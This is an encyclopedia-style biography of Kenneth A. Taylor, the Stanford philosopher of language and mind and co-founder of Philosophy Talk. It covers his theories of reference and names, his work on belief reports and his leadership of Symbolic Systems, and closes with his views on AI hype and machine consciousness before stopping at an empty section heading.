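# Kenneth A. Taylor, Stanford philosopher and co-founder of Philosophy Talk

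## Education and first posts, 1954 to 1995

Kenneth Allen Taylor (1954–2019) was an American philosopher of language and mind who taught at Stanford University from 1995 until his death. Philosophers know him mainly for his work on reference, the relation between an expression or thought and the thing it is about. A wider public knew him from Philosophy Talk, the syndicated radio show he founded with his Stanford colleague John Perry.

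Taylor came from Sandusky, Ohio. He was a first-generation college student and discovered philosophy as an undergraduate at the University of Notre Dame, according to Stanford News' *Stanford philosophy professor and co-host of Philosophy Talk Ken Taylor dies*. He first tried electrical engineering, psychology and mathematics, as Stanford Magazine's *Philosopher and Radio Host* (2020) recounts, and then settled into the Program of Liberal Studies, an interdisciplinary degree based on the great books. In 1977 he became the program's first African American graduate. The changes of subject fit what he later told an interviewer about his childhood. He had loved school and wanted to know how everything worked, according to a summary of the interview by Josh Landy, who co-hosted the radio show in its later years, in Philosophy Talk's *Ken Taylor Tribute* (2019).

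After Notre Dame, he went to the University of Chicago, where he wrote his dissertation under the philosopher of language Leonard Linsky and received his doctorate in 1984. In the same memorial broadcast, Perry was still surprised that Taylor, after a great-books program in college and graduate study with Linsky, knew the whole field, well beyond his supervisor's views. Memorial tributes are rarely detached, but Perry had worked on the same problems for decades and was in a position to judge.

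### The argument over names

When Taylor began his doctorate, philosophers of language were in the middle of a long argument about proper names. In the standard example, the ancient Greeks called a bright body in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, while "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is informative. Yet if a name's meaning is just the thing it stands for, the two sentences seem to mean the same thing. The German logician Gottlob Frege raised this problem, known as Frege's puzzle, in 1892.

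Frege answered that a name has a sense as well as a reference, the sense being a way the thing is presented to a thinker. Philosophers usually develop this idea as descriptivism, the view that a name picks out its bearer through descriptions that speakers associate with it. If speakers associate "Hesperus" with "the brightest starlike body in the evening sky" and "Phosphorus" with "the brightest starlike body in the morning sky", then "Hesperus is Phosphorus" means that one body fits both descriptions, which a sensible person could doubt. Descriptivism also explains how a name can be meaningful when it has no bearer. Some nineteenth-century astronomers believed in a planet inside the orbit of Mercury and named it Vulcan. No such planet exists, but the description associated with the name is still intelligible.

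Saul Kripke attacked this view in lectures at Princeton in 1970, which he later published as *Naming and Necessity*. One of his objections was that a name refers to the same thing in every imagined circumstance, while a description like this one may not. If a collision long ago had knocked Venus into a different orbit, so that nobody ever saw it at dusk, it would still have been Hesperus, but the description would have picked out some other body, or nothing. The name and the description therefore cannot have the same meaning. Kripke also argued that if "Hesperus" simply meant "the brightest starlike body in the evening sky", anyone who understood the name could know without looking up that Hesperus, if it exists, appears in the evening, when in fact people had to learn this by observation.

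Kripke's other objection is probably the hardest to get around, because it concerns what ordinary speakers have in their heads. Many people can say about Richard Feynman only that he was a famous physicist. That description fits many people, yet these speakers still talk about Feynman. Others have a description that fits only one person, but the wrong one. Kripke imagined a speaker whose only belief about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, when an unknown man named Schmidt had actually proved it. A descriptivist has to conclude that this speaker is talking about Schmidt, which hardly anyone finds credible. Kripke proposed instead that someone gives a thing a name and others pick it up, each intending to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. This chain of use determines what the name refers to, whatever the speakers believe.

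Descriptivists could reply by adding the word "actually" to the description, so that "Hesperus" means "the body that is actually the brightest in the evening sky". This answers the case of the displaced planet, but not the Feynman or Schmidt cases.

Many philosophers went further than Kripke and adopted direct reference, the view that a name contributes only its bearer to the proposition a sentence expresses. This brings back Frege's puzzle, because "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" now make the same contribution. A defender of direct reference can answer that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" expresses a trivial proposition but also conveys further information, such as that the two names have one bearer. This is a respectable answer for simple identity sentences.

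It is much less comfortable once the sentence is about what somebody believes. Belief is a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a content, as when someone believes that it is raining. Robert Stalnaker (1990) set out the semantic problem about such states as one of explaining how the content of a belief report depends on the meanings of its parts. Take an imaginary stargazer, Ada, who sincerely says that Hesperus is a planet and just as sincerely denies that Phosphorus is one. Direct reference then leads to trouble in four steps:

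1. What a belief report says depends only on what its parts contribute and on how they fit together.
2. A name contributes only its bearer.
3. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have the same bearer.
4. So "Ada believes that Hesperus is a planet" and "Ada believes that Phosphorus is a planet" say the same thing, and if one is true, so is the other.

Belief reports make the puzzle harder because almost everyone wants to call the first report true and the second false. With "Hesperus is Phosphorus", a defender of direct reference had to explain only why a trivial truth seems interesting, but here the theory appears to assign the wrong truth value.

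Frege rejected the second step for sentences of this kind. He held that a name following "believes that" stands for its usual sense, and that the two names have different senses. But then somebody has to say what those senses are, and if they are descriptions, Kripke's objections apply. Some direct reference theorists accepted the conclusion and held that the second report about Ada is true but misleading, because it suggests that she would put her belief in those words. Perry and Mark Crimmins rejected the first step in 1989. They proposed that a belief report is tacitly about the believer's particular idea of the planet, although no word in the sentence stands for that idea.

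In a 1979 paper, Kripke had made the problem more general with the case of Pierre, a Frenchman who has heard of a fine city called "Londres" and says in French that it is pretty. Pierre later moves to a drab part of London, learns English from his neighbors and says in English that London is not pretty. He never realizes that Londres and London are the same city. If we take him at his word in both languages and translate the French correctly, he believes both that London is pretty and that it is not, though he has made no logical error. We reach this result without using a theory of direct reference to substitute one name for another. So it is not clear that the difficulty about Ada counts against direct reference in particular. It may come from our ordinary practice of reporting beliefs.

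Linsky wrote two books on this subject while Taylor was a student or shortly before, *Names and Descriptions* (1977) and *Oblique Contexts* (1983). An oblique context, in Frege's terminology, is a place in a sentence, such as the clause after "believes that", where replacing a name with another name for the same thing can apparently make a true sentence false. Linsky took Kripke's arguments about necessity seriously, but he stayed much closer to Frege than the direct reference theorists did. Taylor seems to have taken his problems from Linsky but found his own answers. He came to side with the direct reference theorists, and by 2000 he was publishing what he called a "referentialist" account of names, even for names without bearers.

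### Papers on the mind

Before Stanford, Taylor taught at Middlebury College, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, Wesleyan University, the University of Maryland at College Park and Rutgers University. He left North Carolina in 1986, the year the philosopher Lynne Tirrell arrived there and met him, as she recalled for Philosophy Talk. The bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Kenneth A. Taylor* lists five journal articles from 1987 to 1994. Most of them are about the mind as much as about language. The two subjects are connected, because any account of what "Ada believes that Hesperus is a planet" means raises the question of what it is for Ada to have that belief.

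The earliest, *Belief, information and semantic content* (1987), is subtitled "A naturalist's lament". A naturalist here hopes to explain, in terms acceptable to the natural sciences, how a brain state can be about something. One proposal of the 1980s was to start from information. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and perhaps beliefs carry information about the world in a similar way. The standing difficulty is that beliefs can be false, and it is hard to see how information could be. Taylor cites Isaac Levi's "Information and Error", and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith cited Taylor's article in a 1989 paper titled "Misinformation".

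Two years later Taylor asked whether the content of a belief lies inside the believer's head. The background is Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition from water. A person on Earth and that person's double on Twin Earth may be alike on the inside but refer to different liquids when they say "water". Externalists conclude that the contents of thoughts depend partly on the thinker's surroundings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, internalists hold that contents depend only on properties of the thinker's body, such as the brain, and typically call such content narrow.

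Narrow content has an obvious appeal for anyone puzzled by Ada's case. Her belief about Hesperus sends her to a west window at dusk, and her belief about Phosphorus sends her to an east window at dawn, though both beliefs concern the same planet. A functionalist, who defines mental states by their causes and effects, can say that this difference in causal role is itself a difference in content. That would neatly solve Frege's puzzle, at least as it arises for thoughts.

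Taylor (1989), in *Narrow content functionalism and the mind-body problem*, argued against the view that a belief's causal role determines its content, which implies that two beliefs of the same causal type must have the same content. He began with multiple realizability, the idea, popular with functionalists, that the same causal organization can exist in different materials, much as one program can run on different machines. Taylor imagined a "fraternal twin earth", where things match their counterparts on Earth in function but differ in their molecules. Putnam's doubles share their inner makeup as well as their causal organization, but a test of functionalism has to vary the material while keeping the organization fixed. Taylor concluded that beliefs can agree in causal type and still differ in content, even when contents are sorted *de dicto*, that is, by how the believer takes things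 to be rather than by which objects the belief concerns.

A functionalist could answer that a belief's causal role should include its links to things outside the body, so that different surroundings would mean a different role. That might save functionalism, but not narrow content, which was Taylor's target, because the role would no longer depend only on what is inside the thinker.

### Eliminative materialism

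The last of the early papers deals with a more drastic position, eliminative materialism. Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, defined it as the thesis that our common-sense conception of the mind is a radically false theory, which a completed neuroscience will displace rather than merely refine. Philosophers call this conception folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. If Churchland was right, beliefs and desires no more exist than phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

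In *How not to refute eliminative materialism*, Taylor (1994) argued that philosophers could not refute this view without waiting for the neuroscience, though many thought they could. He criticized two kinds of attempt.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit had argued in 1990 that folk psychology was "peculiarly unlikely" to suffer radical revision. As Chalmers summarizes their reasoning in *Part 2* of an annotated bibliography of the philosophy of mind, folk psychology says only that beliefs and desires play a certain functional role, and something in us almost certainly plays that role. So beliefs and desires exist, whether or not they are useful categories for science. Taylor replied that this overestimates the protection a theory gets just from being functional. Even if folk psychology describes roles without specifying the machinery that fills them, he argued, discoveries about that machinery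 can still count against it. In his 1989 paper, Taylor had also criticized functionalism for expecting too much of causal roles, though that paper was about content.

Other critics, among them Lynne Rudder Baker and Paul Boghossian, had argued that eliminativism is incoherent. In Baker's version, someone who denies that there are beliefs puts rational acceptability, assertion and truth at risk, and so undermines their own assertion of the thesis. Baker called this "cognitive suicide". Taylor thought such arguments were fallacious and failed against even the strongest possible form of eliminativism. He also argued that even if they did refute a very strong form, they would leave weaker forms untouched, and the truth of any one of these would be bad enough for folk psychology to justify Churchland's verdict on it.

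Chalmers points out, regarding this second argument, that even a successful proof that there must be beliefs would not show that beliefs cause or explain anything. This looks like the best point in the paper. Common sense says that Ada went to the window because she believed that Hesperus was up. A philosopher who proved that Ada has beliefs, but left open whether they had anything to do with her walking to the window, would have rescued very little of what common sense says about her.

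Rod Bertolet also defended eliminativism against Baker, in a paper printed just before Taylor's in the same volume of *Philosophical Psychology*. The two papers did not settle the matter. Tümkaya (2022), in *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism*, was still answering objections to the view almost thirty years later. Taylor concluded only that certain refutations of eliminativism fail, which does not show that beliefs and desires do not exist, and much of his later work is about what people think and how they manage to think about things.

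### The move to Stanford

By the mid-1990s Taylor was at Rutgers. Perry regarded him as an up-and-coming philosopher of language and pushed hard for Stanford to hire him. In Philosophy Talk's *A Tribute to Ken Taylor*, Perry wrote that it was hard to lure him away because Rutgers had one of the very top philosophy departments. Stanford's department was also strong, and Perry thought that being in California counted in its favor too. Taylor moved to Stanford in 1995.

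## Work on reference, meaning and mind, 1995 to 2021

The first of the four books Taylor wrote at Stanford was a textbook, *Truth and Meaning* (1998), which introduced students to the philosophy of language. It concentrates on truth-conditional semantics, which tries to explain what a sentence means by stating the conditions under which it would be true. Such a theory might pair "Hesperus" with a planet and "is bright" with the set of bright things, and add a rule that "Hesperus is bright" is true just if the planet belongs to the set. A finite stock of words and rules then yields truth conditions for sentences nobody has spoken before. The book includes a chapter on the logician Alfred Tarski, who supplied the model for such theories.

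Another chapter deals with definite descriptions, phrases such as "the tallest tree in Ohio". In Bertrand Russell's analysis, "The tallest tree in Ohio is dying" means that Ohio has exactly one tallest tree and that it is dying. If there were no such tree, the sentence would be false but still meaningful. Direct reference theorists cannot as easily explain how a sentence is meaningful when a name in it refers to nothing, and Taylor spent much of the next twenty years working on names.

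### Names as devices of explicit coreference

In *Reference and the Rational Mind* (2003), which collects essays from about ten years, Taylor defended what he called referentialism, the view that a name contributes only the thing it names to the content of a sentence. He extended this view to words such as "that" and "I", and asked what it implies about the mind. The book's most distinctive idea concerns the grammar of names, and Taylor returned to it in a 2015 essay, "Names as Devices of Explicit Co-reference". According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he held that certain puzzles philosophers had long treated as puzzles about meaning should be solved by looking at the syntax of names.

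Taylor classed names as anaphoric devices, expressions that pick up a reference made elsewhere, as "she" does in "Ada says she is tired". In "Cleveland is on the lake, and Cleveland is bigger than Akron", the second "Cleveland" has to stand for whatever the first one stood for, and a listener who doubted this would have misunderstood the language. Two expressions corefer when they stand for the same thing, and Taylor called coreference of this kind explicit. Repeating "that" does not indicate that the speaker is still talking about the same thing, since someone who points at two boxes in turn can say "That is heavier than that".

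When two different names have the same bearer, the rules of the language do not guarantee that they do. In his last book, *Referring to the World*, Taylor (2021) called this coincidental coreference and contrasted it with the intrinsic coreference of a repeated name.

To answer the objection that many people are called John Smith, Taylor denied that spelling and pronunciation determine which name a speaker is using. On his view, two men called John Smith have two different names that sound alike. Without this answer, he could not claim that repeating "John Smith" guarantees reference to the same man. But it means that speakers cannot always tell whether they have repeated a name. In an example of Kripke's, Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a politician called Paderewski, and does not realize that they are the same person. If Peter has one name, repeating it does not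 make the coreference plain to him. If he has two, what makes them two needs explaining, and the explanation cannot just be that he thinks of Paderewski in two ways, because that would reintroduce Frege's senses.

Linguists may have a different worry, based on a rule of grammar known as Principle C. The rule implies that "John shaved John" is barely acceptable if both names refer to the same man, since English speakers would say "John shaved himself". In a review of *Reference and the Rational Mind*, Palma thought that the rule seemed to conflict with some of Taylor's proposals, but also that Taylor had made an observation about it that linguists should take into account. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because people do say "Even John voted for John", and when we hear "John shaved John" as being about two men, we also hear it as containing two names, one for each man.

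The account works well for Hesperus and Phosphorus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" teaches nobody anything because repeating the name already guarantees a single bearer. Nothing in the language guarantees that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" corefer, and a person can understand both names perfectly without knowing that they do. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can therefore be informative even though each name contributes only Venus.

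In a review of *Referring to the World*, Sainsbury points out that Frege had said only that it was natural to explain such cases by senses. Names can explain them too, and Sainsbury counts this as an improvement on Frege because it is much clearer what a name is than what a sense is. Still, astronomers seem to have discovered something about the sky, not about words. If the proposition is trivial, a referentialist has to say that the discovery was some change in the astronomers' thinking, such as joining two bodies of information about Venus, and that they did not come to believe a new proposition.

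### Swapping names in belief reports

Ada, an imaginary stargazer, says that Hesperus is a planet but denies that Phosphorus is one. Taylor's account explains why nobody can move from "Ada believes that Hesperus is a planet" to "Ada believes that Phosphorus is a planet" by relying on language alone. But even if the speaker and the audience both know that the two names refer to the same planet, most people would still call the second report false, and nothing in the grammar of the names makes it false.

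Taylor also needed to show that ordinary belief reports are closer to *de re* reports, which identify the object a belief is about without specifying how the believer thinks of it. He argued for this in a 2002 article and again in *Referring to the World*. Frege's followers hold that the words after "believes that" display the believer's way of thinking, so the person making the report should not be answerable for them. Taylor looked for cases in which that person plainly is answerable.

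In one of his cases, Smith uses a slur to say that members of some group make poor baseball players. If Jones reports Smith's belief with the same slur, Jones has used it too, and cannot blame Smith for the word. Sainsbury finds this decisive. In another case, Jones sees a man drinking martinis at a party, mistakes him for a woman drinking gimlets, and says that "the woman in the corner drinking gimlets" has had too much. Smith, who knows the facts, cannot correctly report Jones's belief in those words, because Smith would then be taking the belief to be about a woman with a gimlet.

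If the same holds for names, someone who says "Ada believes that Phosphorus is a planet" is using their own name for Venus and normally says something true, though it may mislead. On this view, replacing "Phosphorus" with another name for Venus seems to change whether the report is true, but usually does not.

The argument has limits. Sainsbury mentions "She thought it was a rabbit; but it was a hare", where the speaker is not committed to there being any rabbit, and Taylor himself accepted that words in predicate position often behave differently. A word the speaker is responsible for can also tell us something about the believer. We use belief reports to explain what people do. "Ada went to the west window at dusk because she believed that Hesperus was up" is a good explanation, but replacing "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus" makes it a bad one, even for listeners who know that both names refer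 to the same planet. Taylor's theory of names does not explain that difference by itself, and calling the second report true but misleading seems too weak.

### Santa Claus

If a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence expresses, then "Santa Claus" contributes nothing, and "Santa Claus does not exist" does not express a complete proposition, yet it seems true. In a 2000 article, Taylor accepted that the sentence expresses nothing complete and argued that the truth we hear in it is something the speaker conveys without strictly saying it. Kroon (2016), in *Millianism and the Problem of Empty Descriptions*, illustrates this approach, which Fred Adams and his co-authors share. People associate the name with a description such as "the jolly man who brings presents and lives at the North Pole". Someone who says that Santa does not exist conveys that no such man exists, and we mistake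 what the speaker conveys for what the sentence expresses. The description plays no part in the meaning of the name, so the view is not a form of descriptivism.

Kroon objects with a story about a mother who tells her son Johnny that Santa Claus does not exist. Johnny fails to make the connection, so she adds that she means the nice man he always writes letters to at Christmas. If we replace "Santa Claus" with the description "the jolly man from the North Pole", she has conveyed that the jolly man from the North Pole is the man Johnny writes to, and that he does not exist. In Russell's analysis, the first claim is true only if there is such a man, so she has contradicted herself, although what she told Johnny was sensible.

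Kroon argues that defenders of direct reference can keep their view and accept the contradictory reading, because people often talk within a pretense in ways that would be contradictory if taken literally. If he is right, Taylor's solution of 2000 was incomplete, because it needed some account of pretense as well as a description. Taylor's last book, in which he treated much of our talk as a kind of game, came closer to providing one.

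### Where the place in "It's raining" comes from

In *Sex, breakfast, and descriptus interruptus*, Taylor (2001) also examined how much speakers convey beyond their words. Someone who asks "Have you had breakfast?" normally means this morning, while someone who asks "Have you had sex?" means ever. The two questions have the same grammar, and Taylor traced the difference to common knowledge about how often people do these things.

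"It's raining" looks similar, because a listener usually takes the speaker to mean that it is raining in a particular place. Perry had given the example of someone who looks out at the weather in Palo Alto and says "It's raining". No word in the sentence stands for Palo Alto, but Perry held that the city is part of what the speaker says, and he called it an unarticulated constituent. He reasoned that rain always falls somewhere, so without a place the sentence could not be true or false.

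Taylor agreed that the listener needs a place but rejected this reason. Dancing also has to happen somewhere, yet "Laura danced" expresses a complete claim whether or not anyone has a location in mind. He therefore looked for the difference in the verbs. In his view, the dictionary entry for "rain" includes a slot for the place that undergoes the raining, while the entry for "dance" does not. Context has to fill this slot, but no part of the sentence, even a silent one, has to correspond to it.

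François Recanati replied with an imaginary case, which Martí (2006) sets out in full in *Unarticulated Constituents Revisited*. Rain has become extremely rare, and detectors all over the territory are connected to a single bell in a monitoring room, where a light on a board shows which detector set it off. After weeks of drought the bell rings, and a weatherman in the next room, who cannot see the board, shouts "It's raining!" He has no particular place in mind, and what he says is true if it is raining anywhere in the territory. Recanati (2007), in *It Is Raining (Somewhere)*, concluded that when speakers tacitly refer to a place, they do so for pragmatic reasons, and that this shows nothing about the meaning of weather verbs.

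A defender of Taylor can answer that the slot remains and that the weatherman fills it with the whole territory, or with "somewhere". Recanati considered several attempts to reinterpret the case and argued that his own account was better. Taylor kept the idea of a slot and used the comparison with dancing again in 2019.

Cappelen and Lepore (2007), in *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents*, found both Perry's and Taylor's arguments inconclusive. They think "It's raining" means only that it is raining, with no place included. Listeners look for a place because where it rains determines whether they get wet and whether the roads are slippery. This explains Taylor's contrast fairly well, since we seldom care as much where somebody danced. But if rain anywhere makes "It's raining" true, then a person in dry Palo Alto who says "It isn't raining" nearly always says something false. Cappelen and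 Lepore would have to say that the truth we hear is in what the speaker conveys.

There is also grammatical evidence against the slot. In *The Linguistic Properties of Weather Reports*, Collins (2020) argued that a phrase such as "in Palo Alto" is an optional addition to a weather report, and that when it is absent, nothing in the verb or the structure of the sentence reserves a position for it. If Collins is right, "rain", like "dance", has no slot for a place. Taylor's negative point, that the nature of rain cannot explain why we listen for a place, holds up better against all these objections than the slot does.

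Palma had a more general objection to Taylor's view that reasoning about context can help determine which proposition a speaker expresses, rather than starting only after the listener has grasped it. Palma argued that this makes pragmatics hard to distinguish from rationality in general, whereas we have a fairly precise idea of what syntax does. The weather dispute partly supports this objection, since philosophers can save almost any account by assigning more to context.

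### What semantics can tell us about the world

In *Meaning Diminished*, Taylor (2019) generalized the lesson about rain and dancing. Philosophers often study the meaning of a kind of sentence to learn what exists, but Taylor held that semantics as linguists practice it does not support such conclusions on its own. Donald Davidson, for example, noticed that "Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom" entails "Jones buttered the toast", and explained this by taking the first sentence to mean that there was an event, that it was a buttering of the toast by Jones, and that it took place in the bathroom. On Taylor's view, concluding from this analysis that events exist requires a further premise, because semantics assigns a value to each expression without establishing the nature of the thing assigned. He did not see this as a defect, because psychology, biology and economics also proceed without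 settling metaphysical questions.

Philosophers might try to supply the missing premise by analyzing our concepts. Taylor called this approach the way of ideas and found it in Kant, Frege and P. F. Strawson. He preferred the way of reference, which studies the things themselves. According to the review of *Meaning Diminished* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Taylor makes two main arguments. The first is that analyzing a concept will not show whether it applies to anything. The second is that what people regard as true by definition changes. We now reject much of what people once thought being solid involved, so we should be cautious about whatever seems true by definition today. Taylor did not think he had refuted every version of the way of ideas.

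He gave further arguments from grammar. The verb "hit" takes a hitter and a thing hit, but it does not follow that hitting must involve exactly two things. Languages also describe the same events differently. English speakers usually put the manner of a movement in the verb, as in "ran out", while Spanish speakers tend to put the direction in the verb, as in something like "exited running". This difference in grammar is not a good reason to think that English and Spanish speakers leave rooms differently.

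Taylor thought that when language and reality do not match, speakers often follow rules of use that permit them to say things that are not literally true. We say that the sun rises, and that a person weighs 195 pounds, as though weight did not depend on location. Such talk is reliable because there are related truths, which in the case of weight are truths about mass. The reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews call this idea promising but say that Taylor only hints at how it would work. They also find it surprising that a sentence as ordinary as "Ken dances" might be acceptable without being true.

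Taylor ended the book with an imaginary group of Martians who study human freedom. They observe when people call an action free, investigate what is different about the brains of people held responsible, and never ask whether determinism is true. He recommended that philosophers do likewise. The reviewers object that the Martians take for granted that freedom exists and that people mostly apply the word correctly. People concluded that there were no witches when they found that nobody was in league with the devil, but they went on calling tables solid after finding that tables are mostly empty space. A Martian who studies only the cases that humans call free cannot tell whether further discoveries would lead people to conclude that there is no freedom or to go on calling actions free. This is a serious objection, particularly as Taylor himself discussed both examples.

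### The posthumous book

Taylor began *Referring to the World* as a short introduction to the theory of reference, but it became mainly an introduction to his own views, as he wrote in a post quoted in Goodman's (2024) review of the book. He finished an almost complete draft on the day he died in December 2019, and Perry, Crimmins, Anna-Sara Malmgren and Robin Jeshion prepared it for publication. The book is about how anything in a mind or a language can refer to a thing in the world.

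Taylor answered that two factors are each necessary and together sufficient. The external factor is causal and informational links between a thing and the thinker. The internal factor is the thinker's having representations with the right structure. He called a representation "objectual" if it has the form needed to stand for an object, and "fully objective" if it actually stands for one. "Aristotle" is both, while "Santa Claus" is only objectual. "Santa Claus" fits into sentences exactly as "Aristotle" does, and speakers can repeat it to show that they are still on the same subject, but it stands for nobody.

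This allowed Taylor to say what real and imaginary cases have in common without inventing an object for the imaginary ones. In Philosophy Talk's *Referring to the World* (2021), a broadcast about the book, Jeshion explained that Taylor was resisting the idea that we are always thinking about something in our own minds. Russell had worried that a person might be hallucinating a lemon, and so took thoughts about the lemon to be directly about an inner image. Taylor thought that a person who sees a lemon can think about the lemon itself, while a person who hallucinates one has a thought of the same form that doesn't refer to anything.

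Taylor also distinguished concepts from conceptions. A concept lets someone think about a thing, and a conception is what that person believes about it. Two people with very different ideas of a typical dog can still share the concept of a dog, which is why they can disagree about dogs instead of talking past each other.

Taylor defended this starting point against philosophers who explain meaning by social norms and give reference little or no role. He compared their picture to a jazz combo whose members start without shared rules, adjust to each other, and eventually hold each other to norms that turn noise into music. He agreed that language depends on such norms but argued that it still needs reference, because the norms can govern whole sentences while a sentence's meaning still depends on what its parts refer to.

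Fiction is the clearest case in which one of the two factors is present without the other. Taylor held that there is no Hamlet, yet everyone who discusses Hamlet seems to be discussing the same character. It is the same character because the uses of the name purport to corefer. He was willing to speak of "notional objects" here, but only as a way of talking about these links between uses of a name. People who discuss Hamlet are playing what he called a non-veridical language game, in which they aim at "truth-similitude" rather than literal truth.

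Taylor concluded from this that, strictly speaking, nobody can believe that Pegasus can fly, because there is no proposition to believe. Sainsbury replies that this does not follow merely from the name being empty. We could say that a sentence is true if its subject refers to something that fits the predicate, and false otherwise. "Pegasus can fly" would then express a false belief. That is closer to common sense, but someone who thinks that a name contributes only its bearer cannot accept it unless an incomplete proposition can also be false.

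Taylor held that there are no numbers either, and that pure mathematics is therefore another non-veridical game. Sainsbury asks who wrote this fiction, how it might have gone differently, and how it can help anyone build a real bridge. The last question is the hardest. Taylor could have appealed to nearby truths, as he did for weight, but there he could point to facts about mass. For arithmetic he would need truths about the physical world that don't mention numbers but still explain why the engineer's calculations work.

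## Chairing philosophy, directing Symbolic Systems and thinking about AI, 2001 to 2019

Taylor wrote most of this work while running parts of the university. He chaired the philosophy department from 2001 to 2009, according to The Stanford Daily's *Beloved philosophy professor Ken Taylor dies at 65* (2019). He sat on the Faculty Senate, through which Stanford's professors decide on degrees and academic policy, from 2009 to 2011, in 2015, and again from 2017 to June 2019. In 2018 he joined the Senate's Steering Committee and the governing board of Thinking Matters, a set of courses for first-year students. He also co-directed the Public Humanities Program, part of the university's long-range plan.

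The obituaries cover the dates of these posts better than his work in them. But the linguist Thomas Wasow, who was the university's academic secretary in 2019, told Stanford News that Taylor was "irrepressible" in Senate meetings and almost always the first to raise his hand to question a presentation. Sunwoo Lee, who took his first-year seminar, told the Daily that Taylor believed in "philosophizing" through contrarian dialogues, which he performed like theater. He discussed AI on the radio in much the same way, so it is not always clear which of his statements he believed.

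### Symbolic Systems

In 2009 Taylor became director of the Symbolic Systems Program, Stanford's interdisciplinary degree program on minds and machines. The Faculty Senate had approved the degree in March 1986. According to The Stanford Daily's *Unique to Stanford*, the program's founders belonged to the Center for the Study of Language and Information, a Stanford research center. The first director was the logician Jon Barwise, who had written a book on meaning with Perry. According to the program's own history, "Cognitive Science" was the obvious name, but the founders passed it over.

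The name Symbolic Systems reflects the observation that people and computers can both manipulate symbols. The university's catalog, the Stanford Bulletin, defines the subject as the relationship between natural and artificial systems that represent, process and act on information. Students have to take courses in computer science, linguistics, philosophy and psychology.

In a 1987 report, Wasow, one of the founders, argued for this mixture with the example of a child who answers the phone and has to hand it to an adult. A machine that did the same would need to make out the caller's words, recognize that "Is your mother there?" is a request to fetch her, and know which person in the house is the mother. No single department studies all of this. The second step is a case of a speaker conveying more than the words express, which Taylor had studied for years.

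Taylor told the Daily that a student in Symbolic Systems could not be just a "techie" or a "fuzzy", Stanford slang for people in technical subjects and in the humanities. The program's graduates include Marissa Mayer, who later ran Yahoo, and Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram. The program suited Taylor's philosophy, which gave the structure of mental symbols a large part in explaining thought.

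Stanford News credits Taylor with leading an overhaul of the program's requirements that produced a "massive increase" in enrollments. Neither it nor the Daily gives enrollment figures or identifies the requirements that changed. It is hard to know how much of the growth was due to him. Computer science was growing quickly at Stanford in the 2010s, and a degree combining it with other subjects would probably have attracted more students anyway.

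Taylor's start as director of Symbolic Systems in 2009 is fairly secure, because Stanford Bulletin's *Symbolic Systems* (2008) lists Ivan Sag as director for 2008–09 and Taylor as a member of the program committee. Sources differ slightly on when he left the post. Stanford News reports that he directed the program for the nine years after 2009, which would take him to 2018, while the Daily reports that he stayed until September 2019. The Daily's date is more specific, but it does not rule out the other.

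### Hype about AI

Taylor discussed artificial intelligence mainly on Philosophy Talk and in short posts for the show's website. None of his books is about the subject. He also wrote an essay for Boston Review, "The Robots Are Coming", whose title is a phrase he used on the air to mock AI's "cheerleaders".

The fullest record of Taylor's views on AI is Philosophy Talk's *Conscious Machines* (2019), broadcast six weeks before he died. Landy was his co-host, and their guest was the philosopher Susan Schneider, who wrote *Artificial You*. The next day Taylor published a post, Philosophy Talk's *Machine Consciousness*, which reuses much of the opening dialogue but gives several of Landy's lines as Taylor's own. In the post Taylor seems sure that the human brain is better at telling stories than any computer could be, but on the air Landy said this. Landy also predicted that AI would never do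 philosophy, make scientific discoveries or write stories better than humans can, and Taylor asked how he could be so certain. AI has since made discoveries in mathematics.

Taylor thought people had been announcing conscious, free and superior robots since the 1950s and that nobody should believe the latest announcement. But he also considered AI's potential "practically unlimited", and Landy found the combination confusing.

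His main example of hype was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. In Taylor's version, a software bug produced the decisive move, and IBM shut the machine down rather than reveal this when Kasparov demanded to know how it worked. The story is partly true, but it is wrong that the bug produced the decisive move. Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in February 1996 but lost that match, then won the rematch in May 1997. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, told Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that a bug had made the machine play an arbitrary move near the end of the first game of the rematch, a game it lost.

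Silver suggested that Kasparov mistook the move for a sign of very deep calculation and that this unsettled him in the next game, where he resigned in a position he could probably have drawn. So the bug may have helped Deep Blue, but only by unnerving Kasparov. Kasparov did ask for the machine's records, because he suspected that a human had intervened, and IBM did retire the machine, but IBM later published the records. Chess is a poor example of hype anyway, since ordinary computers now play far better than any human.

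### Why not computer chips?

Taylor thought that machines could be conscious because he saw the brain as just a "fancy hunk of meat". If meat can be conscious, he asked, why deny that a fancy collection of computer chips can be? Landy had said that the brain was special, and that evolution had tuned it over millions of years to do distinctively human things.

Taylor's argument works well against anyone who thinks that consciousness requires an immaterial soul. It is weaker against John Searle, who agreed that the brain is physical but thought that its biology might matter. Meat can also digest food, but it does not follow that computer chips can. Taylor needed the further premise that consciousness depends on how a brain is organized and not on what it is made of. His own 1989 paper against functionalism is a reason to be careful about that premise, because if causal organization does not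 settle what a being believes, it may not settle whether the being feels anything.

He expected conscious machines to be a long way off. Nobody knows how the brain's "wetware" produces consciousness, creativity or compassion, so he doubted that we could soon program software to do it. This argument is weaker because people can build things they don't understand. Evolution produced conscious animals without any understanding of how consciousness works, and Landy raised the possibility that consciousness appears once a system is intelligent enough. In that case, our ignorance would not show that conscious machines are far away, though it would make them hard to recognize. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel was still exploring whether AI could be conscious and what to do if we can't tell, according to UCR Magazine's *Does AI Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026).

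### Building intelligence without copying the mind

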